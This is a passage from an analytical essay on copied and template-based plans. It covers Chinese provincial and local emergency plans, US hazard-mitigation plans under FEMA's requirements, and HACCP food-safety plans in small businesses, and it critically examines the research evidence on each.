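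The published average also conflicts with other numbers in the paper. Fan and Wang state that 16 provinces adopted the national framework in full, only five scored below 70%, and the lowest score was 65.2%. If full adoption means 100%, the average must be at least (16 × 100 + 10 × 70 + 5 × 65.2)/31, or 84.7%. The discrepancy is small and doesn't change the main finding that about half the provinces kept the whole national outline.

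The regional score has a more serious problem. A province earned one point for each valid clause about its own risks, up to five. Yunnan's plan, for example, dealt with infected travellers crossing the border from Myanmar, and Guangdong's with health checks at its ports. But according to Fan and Wang, only five provinces had added such clauses. Even if all five had earned full marks and the rest nothing, the average would be 25/31, or about 0.8, rather than the reported 2.1. The coders must have given points for something else. Henan's plan received one point although, by Fan and Wang's description, it merely called for measures suited to local conditions. That sentence would fit any province, so the average probably overstates how much local analysis the plans contain.

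### Did provinces with better plans respond better?

Fan and Wang also used linear regression to test whether features of the plans predicted how provinces coped with COVID-19.

| Feature of the plan | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| One more type of social monitoring, such as pharmacies or employers | Time to activate the top-level response | 2.34 hours less |
| 100 more characters on departments' duties | Daily growth in cases at the peak | 0.18 percentage points less |
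| One more point for regional characteristics | Work resumed after 30 days | 4.56 percentage points more |

There are good reasons to distrust the last row, which would otherwise be direct evidence that site-specific analysis helps. Richer provinces can afford both better plan-writers and better hospitals, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two with 31 observations. Fan and Wang say that they controlled for GDP and population density, but neither variable appears in their equation or their table of results. They illustrate the effect of social monitoring by comparing Guangdong, which took 18.2 hours to activate its response, with Qinghai, which took 25.1. Guangdong is a wealthy coastal province and Qinghai is a thinly populated plateau, so the difference in response times may have causes other than their plans.

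Many provinces may also have written the clauses after the response they supposedly improved. Provinces activated their top-level responses in January 2020, but 19 of the 31 plans date from 2020 or later, and Fan and Wang attribute 76% of the post-2020 revisions to COVID-19. A province that had coped well would then have had more good practice to write into its plan.

The outcome measures are weak too. Fan and Wang do not explain what starting point they used to measure activation time. Growth in cases at the peak depends on how many infected people had arrived and how many tests the province carried out. The resumption of work depends on the local outbreak and on what people there do for a living.

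Finally, the equation for activation time doesn't fit the data. A regression line of this type must pass through the averages of the variables. With the average of 1,235 words on duties (counted in hundreds) and a regional score of 2.1, the equation gives an average of about 36 hours even if every province had all three types of social monitoring, but elsewhere the paper reports an average response time of 22.6 hours. Until someone reproduces the analysis from the original data, it can't support any conclusion about whether local content improves a response.

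### City rail plans

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes a specialised emergency plan effective?*, examined 33 cities' plans for emergencies on metros and other urban railways. They drew up 42 items in nine groups and gave each plan one point or none per item. A plan's score was the sum of its nine group averages, so the maximum was 9. Scores ranged from 7.00 for Wuxi to 8.47 for Tianjin and Jinan.

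The plans varied little in completeness, but Li and colleagues did not compare the texts sentence by sentence, so it is unknown how much wording they shared. Their list also favours conventional plans, because they based it partly on the national drafting standard for rail emergency plans and partly on the most frequent words in the 33 plans. A city therefore scored well for including what other cities include.

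The plans differed more in their analysis of local risks. Shanghai's had a chapter on the dangers arising from people, machines, the environment and management, while 27 of the 33 plans had no risk assessment at all. Those cities may have kept an assessment in a separate document, since the Measures require one as a basis for the plan, not as a chapter in it. The scoring gave cities little reason to include one, because risk assessment was one of three items in its group and omitting it lowered a plan's score by a third of a point out of nine. Shanghai came only sixth because its plan lacked other items, such as study of the lessons after an emergency.

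Li and colleagues concluded that cities had "transplanted" much of the framework and content of their plans and paid too little attention to the specific dangers of underground spaces. They also cited the 2021 flood on Line 5 of the Zhengzhou metro, where managers took two hours to stop the trains and, by this account, never activated an emergency response. Zhengzhou's plan was not in the sample, and a better plan would not have helped if nobody had used it.

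### Plans as ritual

Several Chinese researchers describe a failure they call ritualization, in which officials draft the plan, hold the drills and announce in an emergency that they have activated it, then ignore it or follow only parts of it. It is a form of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Wang, Zhang and Tang found it in a field study of 44 townships in 22 provinces. They distinguished plans that did not work, worked too late, worked only in part or lost their value in use. They argued that the direct cause in every case was that the written rules had no authority when officials had to solve a practical problem.

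Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem in the cities of Jiangsu, one of China's richest provinces. They collected 1,485 questionnaires, interviewed 30 emergency staff and 30 residents, and read 85 plans. Sixty-five of the plans came from urban communities, the lowest level of city administration, and the researchers judged 27 of those to be highly similar. These 27 plans repeated general measures from equivalent plans and ignored the community's location, population and stocks of supplies. The researchers gave no threshold for "highly similar" and did not apply the label to most of the community plans.

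One community's plan, for example, contains sentences that any community in China could adopt unchanged. It requires "the main person in charge" to lead the emergency team to the scene and adds that "the community should carry out the early rescue", without specifying who would do the rescuing or how.

In the survey, 67.3% of respondents thought their community's plan unfeasible, and 60.2% found the division of responsibility unclear. These are opinions from a group that was hardly typical of residents, as 86% had degrees. The interviews are more informative about causes. A community manager said that few staff follow the plan in an emergency because they must follow their leaders' orders and cannot object if these differ from the plan. Tailoring the plan to the community would not solve that problem.

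### The Pingle fire plan and the campaigns against copying

In February 2024 the government of Pingle County, in the southern region of Guangxi, issued a forest-fire plan that contained hydrological information about a county in neighbouring Hunan province. The drafters had forgotten to remove the names of the other county's townships. According to Sixth Tone's *Carbon Copies* (2025), Chinese media exposed the error in July 2025. The county admitted the copying, corrected the plan and began an internal investigation.

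A template cannot fully explain this case, because an official outline can require a description of local waters without supplying one for Pingle. Someone had to find another county's text and paste it in. The outline probably made this easier, because a section written for one county fits under the same heading in another's plan. It may also have prompted the copying, if the drafters had to fill a heading for which they had no data. As with the walruses in the Gulf plans, the leftover names show that nobody with local knowledge read the section carefully before the county issued it.

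Xinglong township in Chongqing seems to have adapted its forest-fire plan, *兴隆镇2025年森林防火应急预案* (2025), from a plan for a different kind of emergency. One of its stated aims is to reduce the harm that forest-fire prevention and control causes to public health. Most likely, someone took a plan for disease outbreaks and replaced the name of the emergency throughout. The plan's scope also includes floods that threaten the town. However, it names the officials responsible for each task, the kind of local detail that the community plan in Jiangsu lacked.

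Another case came to light in Wutai County, Shanxi, in the same month as the Pingle case. A report on an official's flood-control inspection in Wutai shared 320 of its 390 characters with a report on a different official's visit to a scenic area four days earlier. From late October 2025, several provinces ran campaigns against "recycling old drafts" and copying material. One municipal bureau in Inner Mongolia promised writing courses, stricter review and heavier punishments.

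Geoffrey Chun-fung Chen, a scholar of Chinese politics, told Sixth Tone that officials copy because promotion depends too much on paperwork and they lack the time, staff and money for field research. If he is right, writing courses will do little to reduce copying. Hu Xiaodong, a professor of public administration, suggested using AI to check documents for plagiarism, although another academic, Steven Hai, warned that generative AI had also made copying easier. A plagiarism check would have caught the Hunan text in Pingle's plan, but it would miss a plan with original wording and no useful content. It would also flag a township that had sensibly copied the county's procedure for reporting a fire.

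### Does a common structure help governments work together?

Some copying is deliberate and useful. When a forest fire is too large for a county's crews, the city may have to take over, and officials at each level can use a shared severity scale to tell when to hand over command. Fan and Wang criticise uniform plans but accept that a common framework helps provinces carry out national policy consistently. They propose keeping nine compulsory core clauses and reserving 15% of each plan for local content.

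Plans with a common structure can also include local detail. Xiong and colleagues found that the state railway company's plans have the same main headings from head office to station, but that stations add information about their surroundings and rescue training. Longhua district in Haikou has a chapter on local fire risk in its *海口市龙华区森林火灾应急预案* (2022), with sections on high-risk areas, fuel, terrain and climate, and human activity. Tongliang, a district of Chongqing, has a general forest-fire plan and a separate one for a forest park. The park plan, the district fire command's *重庆市铜梁区西温泉山市级森林公园森林火灾应急专项预案* (2023), opens with the park's boundaries, its roughly 18,700 residents and its lack of rivers or streams.

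There is much less evidence that similar plans improve coordination. In the Jiangsu survey by Zhang and colleagues, 57.6% of respondents saw no strong links between the emergency plans, and 56.8% thought their community's plan was inconsistent with higher-level plans. Governments need to agree on thresholds and duties to work together, but the plans are often vague about both. The national health plan names four grades of emergency, but Wang and colleagues point out that it describes only the highest, listing seven types without measurable criteria. Fan and Wang found clear lists of departmental duties in only 12 of the 31 provincial plans. They report that seven provinces were slow to distribute supplies during the pandemic because it was unclear which tasks belonged to the industry department and which to the civil affairs department.

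## Local disaster-mitigation plans in the United States

American hazard-mitigation plans deal with the years before a disaster, whereas Chinese emergency plans mostly cover what officials should do once one has begun. An American plan describes the hazards a county or town faces and proposes ways to reduce future damage, such as enlarging drains or moving houses off a flood plain. Under the Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000, a local government must adopt a plan to be eligible for federal mitigation grants, both before and after a disaster (Topping, 2010, *Using National Financial Incentives to Build Local Resiliency*). The aim was to make communities think systematically about their risks before they asked for money.

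Participation is voluntary and began slowly. The requirement took effect in November 2004, and *Local hazard mitigation plans* estimated that three years later 67% of the country's local governments still had no approved plan. The share varied greatly between states, but not with their wealth or exposure to hazards. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *Survey of Hazard Mitigation Planning* (2012) counted over 26,000 jurisdictions that had developed plans. About 70% of the population lived in places with a current one. Plans expire after five years, so local governments must keep updating them to stay eligible.

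### The federal rule and FEMA's checklist

Section 201.6 of title 44 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists what a local mitigation plan must contain. The plan must record how the local government prepared it and who took part. It must include a risk assessment that describes the type, location and extent of every natural hazard that can affect the area, past events, the probability of future events, and the hazards' effects on the community. A mitigation strategy must state goals, analyse a range of specific actions against each hazard, and explain how the government will rank the actions and carry them out. The plan also needs a schedule for monitoring and updates, and proof of formal adoption.

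The risk assessment and the strategy need site-specific analysis, because one county's flood history does not apply to another and the rule treats the risk assessment as the factual basis for the proposed actions. Many towns share a plan with their county. A joint plan must cover each town's risks where they differ from those of the whole area, and include actions for each town. The rule recommends, but does not require, that planners count the buildings in hazard areas and estimate possible losses in dollars. The sections on process, maintenance and adoption need little local analysis, so neighbouring counties could share most of their wording without harm.

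The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews each plan. FEMA wrote its *Local Mitigation Plan Review Guide* (2011) to help federal and state reviewers assess plans fairly and consistently. The guide separated a checklist of legal requirements from a general assessment, in which reviewers could comment on a plan's strengths and suggest improvements. The completed form for Littleton, Massachusetts, FEMA's *Local Mitigation Plan Review Tool* (2025), is still similar. Reviewers marked requirements as met or not met and listed a revision that the town had to make. They could also give feedback, but the highest mark for a requirement was "met".

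FEMA's list of requirements is a looser template than the 22 numbered sections that American regulators suggested for oil-spill plans in the Gulf of Mexico. In a 2025 statement, FEMA said that it does not prescribe the form of a plan, and that an update may be small if little has changed locally. The list still gives planners an obvious outline. FEMA has revised it several times, and FEMA's *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Side-by-Side Comparison* (2022) compared the old and new requirements but left out the explanatory text, which FEMA had also updated. Cal OES's *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Side-by-Side Comparison* (2025), from California's emergency-services office, did the same for the next revision. Such comparisons save reviewers time, and they also show busy planners the minimum needed for approval.

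### What scores high and what scores low

Researchers have scored the quality of these plans since soon after the Act took effect. Philip Berke, Gavin Smith and Ward Lyles (2012) assessed state plans against six principles. Goals, a fact base and policies concern a plan's direction, while implementation, coordination between organisations, and participation concern action.

A later study applied the same principles to rural counties' plans. The researchers drew 12 counties at random from each of eight southeastern states and obtained 84 of the 96 plans, all adopted between 2004 and 2009. Two trained coders marked only whether each item listed under a principle was present. Both coders read one plan in six, and they agreed on 90% of the items in those plans. A plan's score for each principle was the share of that principle's items it contained, multiplied by 10.

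| Principle | Average score out of 10 | What the federal rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fact base | 5.1 | Hazards, past events, probability and effects |
| Goals | 4.4 | Goals for reducing long-term vulnerability |
| Participation | 4.2 | A record of who took part and how |
| Implementation | 1.6 | Ranking and administration of actions, and a schedule for updates |
| Policies | 1.5 | A range of actions for each hazard, of the local government's choosing |
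| Coordination | 1.1 | A chance for neighbours and other agencies to take part |

The high scores are for things the rule requires, and the fact base, which scored highest, is the part the rule describes in most detail. But the rule also requires an explanation of how the local government will carry out its actions, and implementation scored only 1.6. Cost and politics may explain the scores better than the rule does. Stopping people from building on a flood plain costs more money and loses more votes than describing it. Many of the counties had mapped their hazards and estimated the number of vulnerable buildings, but this local analysis had little influence on their proposals, which included only better emergency management or protective structures and did not consider moving buildings out of danger.

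Some of the differences between scores also come from the method. The list had 13 items for participation and 184 for coordination, so the average county scored 4.2 for participation with five or six items but only 1.1 for coordination with about 20. Comparisons between groups of counties on the same principle are therefore more reliable than comparisons between principles.

Lyles, Berke and Smith (2014) scored 175 randomly chosen local plans from coastal areas of six states. These plans scored considerably higher than the rural plans on five of the six principles and lower on the fact base. All the plans came under the same federal rule, so the rule alone cannot explain the poor rural scores.

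### Little improvement from one update to the next

To test whether local governments learned from writing their first plan, Lyles and three colleagues compared it with the second in 84 jurisdictions in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. This is a different sample from the 84 rural counties. The jurisdictions adopted their first plans in the late 2000s and their second in the mid-2010s. According to the University of Kansas' *Study shows little improvement in mandated disaster plans despite required updates* (2023), overall quality was mediocre both times.

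Public engagement improved notably, links between mitigation plans and other local plans (such as those for transport) improved modestly, and policies on land use and on protecting property improved little, if at all. This order roughly follows the federal requirements. A local government must document how it involved the public and describe a process for working its mitigation plan into other plans where appropriate, but the rule does not require it to restrict building anywhere. The order also follows political difficulty, since holding a public meeting does not threaten anyone's property. Lyles blamed a lack of political will more than a lack of knowledge and pointed to developers' influence over local governments, but he also faulted FEMA for not requiring land-use planning. The two explanations are compatible, since FEMA may have left land use optional because it is so contentious.

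### Why plans differ under one federal rule

States vary in how much they help local governments. *The Role of the State in Building Local Capacity and Commitment* (Smith, Lyles and Berke, 2013) identifies six kinds of state support: staff for mitigation work, programme funding and policymaking, cost-sharing, technical assistance, help raising local awareness, and support for land-use measures. States can also add their own requirements, and FEMA's *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Guide* has an optional section for them.

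The clearest evidence that an added requirement changes what plans contain comes from California, where a state law, SB 379, required local governments to address adaptation to climate change. *Improving the quality of climate change adaptation planning* scored plans from before and after the law took effect, using criteria that researchers had developed for voluntary plans, and found a significant improvement. Because the criteria did not come from the law, the higher scores reflect more than a match with its requirements. But concern about the climate was growing anyway, and without a comparison group in another state it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the law produced. The state enforced the law only loosely, so many of these governments must have been willing to do the work.

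The membership of the committee that writes the plan also matters. Mitigation planning often falls to emergency managers, who know more about response than about zoning. One regression analysis, controlling for state and local factors, examined whether plans contained more land-use policies when local planners had served on the committee. The researchers concluded that committees needed more local planners. Participation by residents may help as well. Raymond Burby found in 2001 that plans had 76% more mitigation measures where planners aimed to give citizens influence than elsewhere, although governments that involve the public may be more ambitious to begin with.

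Small governments have fewer resources for planning. In a 2012 comparison of 57 southeastern counties, Jennifer Horney and colleagues found that urban counties scored higher on all three principles of direction, probably because they had more planners, better mapping and more time for meetings. Rural counties scored higher on implementation and coordination, perhaps because their few officials already know each other and find it easier to work together. The 84 rural plans, however, scored poorly on both. Frazier and colleagues (2013) also found large differences between urban and rural plans in Washington State, where rural counties concentrated on response. They warned that national criteria can produce plans too broad to suit local hazards.

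### Consultants, copied text and the Louisiana plans

Consultants prepared 68 of the 84 rural plans, or 81%, and federal mitigation grants helped to pay for 51. The researchers described such plans as boilerplate and suggested that the federal framework gave counties a reason to have a plan but not to write a good one. They may be right, but they did not compare the wording of the plans or report whether the 16 counties that did not use a consultant wrote better ones. A poor county with no planner might have produced a worse plan alone. Lyles, Pennel and Riley (2024) compared inland communities, and one of their three research questions was how the influence of consultants varied. Their project, *Headwinds in the Heartland*, covered only six counties in the Southern Plains, so it can show how consultants work but not how common a practice is.

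There is better evidence of uniform content from Louisiana. Gall, Li and Friedland (2024), in *Strategic hazard mitigation planning*, collected 7,729 proposed actions from 64 local plans and classified each by FEMA's project-type codes and by the government power it relied on. Most were building and infrastructure projects. Coastal and inland parishes (Louisiana's counties) proposed much the same types of action, despite their different risks. This similarity is surprising because, as *State Mandate Influences on FEMA‐Approved Hazard‐Mitigation Plans* notes, each place is supposed to choose actions that suit its own needs and population.

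However, project codes are a coarse measure. Two parishes that each propose to enlarge a drain get the same code, even if one parish's engineer modelled a storm surge and the other's modelled a blocked creek. The result therefore shows that parishes chose from the same set of project types, but it does not show that they copied each other or skipped the analysis. They may favour construction because federal grants pay for it.

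A shared author is another possible cause. According to LSU SDMI's *Hazard Mitigation*, a disaster-management institute at Louisiana State University supports planning in 60 of the state's 64 parishes, from the first risk assessment to FEMA approval. This is its current role, which may differ from its role in the plans that Gall and colleagues read. Comparing the parishes it helped with the rest would be informative but largely inconclusive, because only four are outside the programme.

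Baja and Cullen's *New and Improved Hazard Mitigation Plan* provides passages on social, ecological and climate matters for planners to paste in unchanged or adapt, arranged in the order of FEMA's sections. The pasted text may introduce subjects that a small town would otherwise have left out, so copying can widen a plan's coverage without adding any local analysis.

Researchers can use software to measure copying directly. One team used it to find reused passages in 1,015 federal environmental impact statements by 22 agencies, and examined whether reuse varied with the agency, the location or the consulting firm. Mitigation plans could be tested the same way, but recent large-scale work on them has looked at subject matter instead. In *Environmental Justice in Hazard Mitigation*, Wu, Vu and Lyles (2026) used computational methods on plans from across the country and found that content on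 environmental justice was most concentrated in the place-based risk assessments. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, has compiled an inventory of current local and tribal plans, which could supply the texts for a study of copying.

### A minimum, or also a limit?

The checklist fairly clearly raises the minimum content of plans. Thousands of places adopted plans after the Act, and reviewers can send back a plan that lacks a required element. The California results also suggest this effect. Berke found in the 1990s that state planning mandates led communities without plans to write them, though not necessarily good ones.

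The main evidence that the checklist discourages governments from doing more is that plans cluster just above the minimum for federal funding, as Lyles and his colleagues found. Lyles compared the plans to homework in which most students "just aim for the minimum standard to get by". But plans would cluster there even if the checklist had no effect on ambitious governments. Reviewers return weak plans until they meet the minimum, and towns that want only to qualify for grants would do no more than required under any rule. To show that the checklist held plans back, researchers would need to find communities that had been doing more and cut back to the required elements, or that put so much effort into compliance that they had none left for analysis.

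The PNNL findings are only loosely consistent with the idea that planners keep to the list. The federal rule covers natural hazards, and a power failure is not one. In the plans PNNL reviewed, planners usually treated damage to energy systems as a consequence of another hazard and less often profiled it separately. They might have done so without the rule, since this is a sensible way to describe a blackout caused by a hurricane.

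In the California study, most local governments chose to meet the state's new climate requirement in their hazard-mitigation plans, which is evidence that FEMA's format does not strictly limit what a plan can include. But the federal scheme does not reward local governments for adding material. A state that earns FEMA's "enhanced" status can receive mitigation funds worth up to 20% of certain federal disaster spending, compared with 15% for a state with a standard plan. Local governments have no such higher grade, so a plan that barely passes makes a town as eligible as an excellent plan would.

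### From plan to action

Lyles and his colleagues cite research that links better plans to lower losses. The best-known study, by Arthur Nelson and Steven French (2002), found less damage from the 1994 Northridge earthquake in parts of California where local plans dealt better with earthquakes. A state mandate older than the federal Act required those plans. Places with good plans may also have had stricter inspectors or newer houses, so the link does not prove that the plans prevented the damage.

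Evidence about what happens to plans under the Act is less encouraging. A study of 40 counties in three western states found that the counties had included few of their mitigation plans' proposals in their general development plans, although this varied considerably by state and type of hazard. Sullivan found in a University of Kansas thesis that more socially vulnerable counties received more federal mitigation money for emergency management and for protecting property, but less for buying land, which can move people out of danger altogether.

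In seven of the southeastern rural counties, researchers interviewed 21 people who worked in emergency management, planning or related jobs. Most knew their county had a plan, but few outside emergency management knew what was in it or what their own role was. Some said writing it had helped them identify weak points and cooperate with other agencies. One described the result as more of a risk assessment and a history of disasters than a plan for reducing damage. A county needs an approved plan to qualify for the grants, but has little federal incentive to carry it out.

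## Food-safety plans of small businesses

In a takeaway or village bakery, the cook often writes the food-safety plan. European Union law nevertheless requires food businesses of every size, except farms and other primary producers, to run procedures based on hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). HACCP is a method of finding the steps at which food can become dangerous and controlling them. This requirement is a form of management-based regulation.

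### One control point, step by step

The *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), explains the seven principles of HACCP for small meat and poultry plants. A takeaway that cooks chicken curry in large pans can serve as an example, with invented figures.

The owner begins with a hazard analysis, following the chicken from delivery to the customer and listing what could cause harm, such as salmonella in the raw meat. The owner then looks for critical control points. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Food Safety Management Systems*, using the EU regulation's wording, defines these as steps where control is essential to prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is one, because no later step in this kitchen would kill the bacteria. Clean floors and pest control also matter,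 but they are general hygiene measures, known as prerequisite programmes.

Each control point needs a critical limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable results, such as 75°C at the centre of the thickest piece. To monitor it, the cook puts a probe thermometer into several pieces from each pan and writes down the lowest reading. If that is 68°C, the corrective action is to put the pan back on the heat, measure again and find the cause, perhaps an overfilled pan. To verify that the system itself works, the owner might test the thermometer in boiling water every week and compare the number of readings in the log with the number of pans cooked. The last principle is to keep records of all this.

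A copied plan can have the right temperature limit but the wrong procedure for the kitchen. The temperature that kills salmonella is the same in every kitchen, so a business loses nothing by copying the limit. Whether chicken reaches that temperature after twenty minutes on the hob depends on the pan, the burner and the size of the pieces. The layout of the kitchen matters too, because bacteria can get back onto cooked chicken from a board used for raw meat.

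### Templates for firms without specialists

FSIS publishes generic HACCP models, each for one category of food processing. According to FSIS's *HACCP 101*, a model includes a flow diagram, a product description, a hazard analysis, a finished plan and monitoring logs, but plants should not use it "as is". Food Safety Magazine similarly reported that a plant using a model for beef should change the flow diagram to match its own process and take its critical limits from scientific documents or other reliable sources.

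These conditions are sensible but hard for the intended users to meet. FSIS's *Generic HACCP Model for Heat Treated, Shelf Stable Meat and Poultry Products* describes its main audience as small and very small plants with the least experience of HACCP. Owners of these plants need the model most but are the least likely to notice where it does not fit. FSIS has dealt with some differences between plants by publishing more than one model, such as the two for poultry slaughter plants under different inspection systems.

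The British pack, *Safer Food, Better Business*, prescribes more of the text. The Food Standards Agency, the national food regulator, publishes it as a set of sheets called "safe methods", which the owner completes before starting work and updates when the operation changes. It also includes a diary, in which staff make an entry every day and note anything unusual or anything that goes wrong. The sheets cover cooking, chilling, cleaning, cross-contamination and management, according to Basingstoke and Deane Borough Council's *Safer Food Better Business (SFBB)*. Hyndburn Borough Council's *Safer Food Better Business (SFBB)* says that the Agency, more than 50 local authorities, and associated small businesses and experts developed the pack, and that its approach differs from traditional HACCP, which has seven principles.

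A diary that records only problems saves a cook from writing down dozens of normal temperatures, but it gives an inspector less evidence, because a page with no problems recorded may mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody checked.

Two cafés that use the pack will have much of the same text in their plans, because the Agency wrote it, but the parts the owners fill in can differ. The pack also has separate versions for different kinds of business. Sandwell Council's *Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point (HACCP)* mentions packs for retailers and for restaurants serving Chinese or South Asian food.

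The EU has gone further and reduced the analysis it expects of small businesses. The European Food Safety Authority's *Food safety* warned that a HACCP plan can be too demanding for a shop with a handful of staff. It proposed simpler guidelines on the main hazards at each stage, the practices that make them more likely, and suitable controls. The European Commission then issued guidance for businesses such as butchers, bakeries and ice-cream shops. Food Safety News' *EU guidance covers food safety in small firms and for food donations* (2020) reported that, under this guidance, good hygiene practices may be enough in a small shop, without separate HACCP procedures. The Commission's *Commission Notice on the implementation of food safety management systems* (2022), which revised a 2016 notice, also covers flexibility for certain businesses. The Commission has in effect accepted that the risks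 in many small shops are similar enough for them to share one analysis.

### How small firms understood compliance

Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp studied how small British food businesses responded to the duty to analyse their own hazards. Their work, including a 2005 article, found that owners took compliance to mean "doing all they were told to" at an inspection or advisory visit, and that the law itself had little relevance to them. *Risk Regulation and Compliance* (Hutter and Amodu, 2008), a paper for a public inquiry into a food poisoning outbreak, cites this finding and concludes that rules which leave businesses to regulate themselves under state supervision suit large, well-informed companies best.

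*Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises* (Yapp and Fairman, 2006) describes case studies of catering businesses in England and Wales. The article doesn't state how many businesses were studied, but judging by its chart there were about 80. For each business, the researchers read the council's inspection history, interviewed the owner and assessed the premises themselves, so they could compare what owners said with what was happening in the kitchen.

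A quarter of the businesses had never heard of hazard analysis, and about 42% of the owners did not understand what it meant or how to do it. Only about a quarter of the businesses had a written analysis, and only half of those had ever reviewed it. The law at the time did not require a written analysis, which partly explains why so few businesses had one.

Most owners relied on inspectors to tell them what was wrong. More than four-fifths chose not to comply with some requirements because they distrusted the inspectors or the rules. One publican judged food temperature by touch: "I usually find the best test is the finger test". Lack of time was an obstacle for about 54% of the businesses. Owners who understood hazard analysis had no time to write it down, and the others had no time to do it at all.

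Yapp and Fairman found that all the businesses with written hazard analyses had received help from a council inspector or a consultant. Inspectors often gave owners a checklist of points to include, and the owners then regarded the plan as the inspector's responsibility. This is evidence for one of the main objections to templates, since supporters of self-regulation expect people to be more committed to rules they devise themselves. But councils that used prescriptive checklists were also the most effective at getting businesses to carry out hazard analysis.

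The study included no plans that owners had written alone, so it does not show how owners would have felt about them. Owners who had attended seminars or received advisory visits understood the principles better and had carried out more of the requirements. This suggests that explaining the reasons for a rule helps, although keener owners may have been more likely to attend seminars.

### Kitchens before and after a plan

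Some evidence suggests that *Safer Food, Better Business* changes what people do, but most of it comes from people close to the project. Taylor's *Understanding and managing risk* (2007), a University of Salford thesis on developing and evaluating the pack, reported better knowledge, attitudes and behaviour after six months and after three years. The study relied on in-depth interviews, and people may make their habits sound better than they are when talking to someone connected with a new system. Taylor's *Application of HACCP principles in the independent restaurant sector*, another Salford thesis on the pack, found support for some traditional ways of testing food by the senses. Distrust of thermometers therefore has some basis, though testing food by touch gives no temperature reading to show an inspector.

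The most promising source on hygiene on the premises is a 2008 doctoral thesis by N. Acosta on small caterers in Birmingham. *Implementation of Food Safety Management Systems in small food businesses in Cyprus* (Charalambous, Fryer and colleagues, 2015) cites it as showing that the pack significantly improved hygiene. The Cyprus study did not test the pack, but it took direct measurements in kitchens and separated the effects of basic hygiene from those of a HACCP plan.

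The researchers followed 50 Cypriot businesses, none with more than 21 employees, from 2005 to 2008. They assessed each business before any changes and after each of four stages: basic hygiene programmes, a HACCP plan written for that business, a stricter national standard, and the international standard ISO 22000. Each time, they completed a 175-item audit, and laboratories swabbed a steel surface and tested five high-risk foods. The table gives median audit scores and rounded bacterial counts, converted from the published averages of logarithms.

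| Stage | Cleaning (out of 20) | Process control (out of 18) | Bacteria per cm² of surface | Failed food samples (out of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 12 | 11 | 1,600 | 21 |
| Basic hygiene programmes | 18 | 13 | 600 | 15 |
| Individual HACCP plan | 19 | 14 | 480 | 15 |
| National standard | 18.5 | 15 | 740 | 22 |
| ISO 22000 | 17 | 13 | 910 | 27 |

Most of the improvement came before the businesses had a HACCP plan. Basic hygiene measures raised the cleaning score by six points, and the individual plan added one more. Bacterial counts fell by almost two-thirds in the hygiene stage and by a further fifth in the HACCP stage. Analysing each kitchen individually therefore seems to have added a little to measures that nearly every kitchen needs. The figures for food samples are weaker evidence because the differences between stages were not statistically significant.

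Charalambous and colleagues attributed the later decline to the complexity of the two standards. The share of owners who said they were considering giving up their system rose from 10% at the first survey to 90% at the last. Complexity is a plausible explanation, but owners may also have grown tired after two years of visits or resented the cost. The study had no control group because the government required every business to take part, and one of the researchers worked as the businesses' consultant.

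When the team returned in 2014, five businesses had closed. Of the other 45, only seven still used HACCP. The remaining 38 had kept their basic hygiene programmes and a few records, which is close to what EU guidance now accepts from many small shops. The team did not audit them again, so it is unknown whether their food was less safe without the HACCP plan.

### The butcher in Bridgend

In September 2005 an outbreak of E. coli O157 affected 44 schools in south Wales. The Independent's *One butcher to blame for fatal E.coli outbreak* reports 157 cases, and Food Manufacture's *Food inspection failures allowed Wales E.coli outbreak* (2009) reports 118 confirmed cases. Mason Jones, aged five, died. The main source was cooked meat from John Tudor & Son, a butcher in Bridgend. William Tudor, who ran the firm, went to prison for a year after admitting he had put unsafe food on the market.

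The firm's HACCP plan, mentioned earlier, made impossible claims about cooling and didn't cover bought-in products. Controlling the cooking temperature offers no protection when meat arrives already cooked and picks up bacteria afterwards. *The Butcher of Wales* (barfblog, 2008) reported that the public inquiry heard the firm had packed raw and cooked meat on the same vacuum-packing machine. Hugh Pennington, the bacteriologist who chaired the inquiry, had led an earlier one into a Scottish outbreak that killed 21 people. In 1997 he had recommended that butchers use separate equipment for raw and cooked meat, so the danger was well known.

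Tudor's business was an extreme case of decoupling. Even a perfect plan might not have prevented the outbreak, because he ignored basic hygiene. According to FarmingUK's *Inquiry into E coli case in Wales where butcher was jailed*, he falsified important safety records and misled inspectors. An expert report to the inquiry called the cleaning of equipment "completely inadequate", and staff came to work with stomach bugs (News Sniffer, *E.coli staff 'worked while sick'*).

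Bridgend council's inspectors had opportunities to notice the problems at Tudor's firm. One accepted without checking Tudor's claim that his staff had hygiene certificates, although nobody had trained them. According to barfblog's *E.coli butcher*, the officer responsible for advising on the plan had been in the job for only a few months. Pennington held Tudor responsible for the outbreak but also found that the council had not assessed or monitored the firm's plan well enough. He thought the existing hygiene rules should have been enough to prevent the outbreak.

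Reading the plan would have exposed only some of the faults. An officer with some knowledge of physics could have spotted the faulty cooling claims that way. To discover that the plan omitted bought-in meat, the officer had to compare it with what was in the cold store. To find out about the shared packing machine, the officer had to watch the staff work or ask them about it.

The criticisms of the plan do not concern copying, so the case is poor evidence against templates. A standard sheet on cross-contamination might even have helped by giving a new inspector a reason to ask about the packing machine, although Tudor could still have filled it in falsely.

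### A generic plan or no working plan

Without a generic plan, many small firms would realistically have no working plan. Before written plans became compulsory, about three-quarters of the businesses that Yapp and Fairman studied had none. An earlier Cypriot survey, cited by Charalambous and colleagues, estimated that only 17% of food businesses had adopted HACCP and that more than half of small ones did not know what it was.

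Paying someone to write an individual plan also has drawbacks. In Cyprus, putting the systems in place cost an average of €10,750 per business, based on the consultants' hours, and most of the owners later abandoned HACCP. West Northamptonshire Council sells a printed *Safer Food Better Business (SFBB)* pack for retailers, with a four-week diary, for £31. A template that gets a café owner to separate raw meat from cooked and check the fridge every day does more for customers than a better analysis that the owner never writes or soon abandons.

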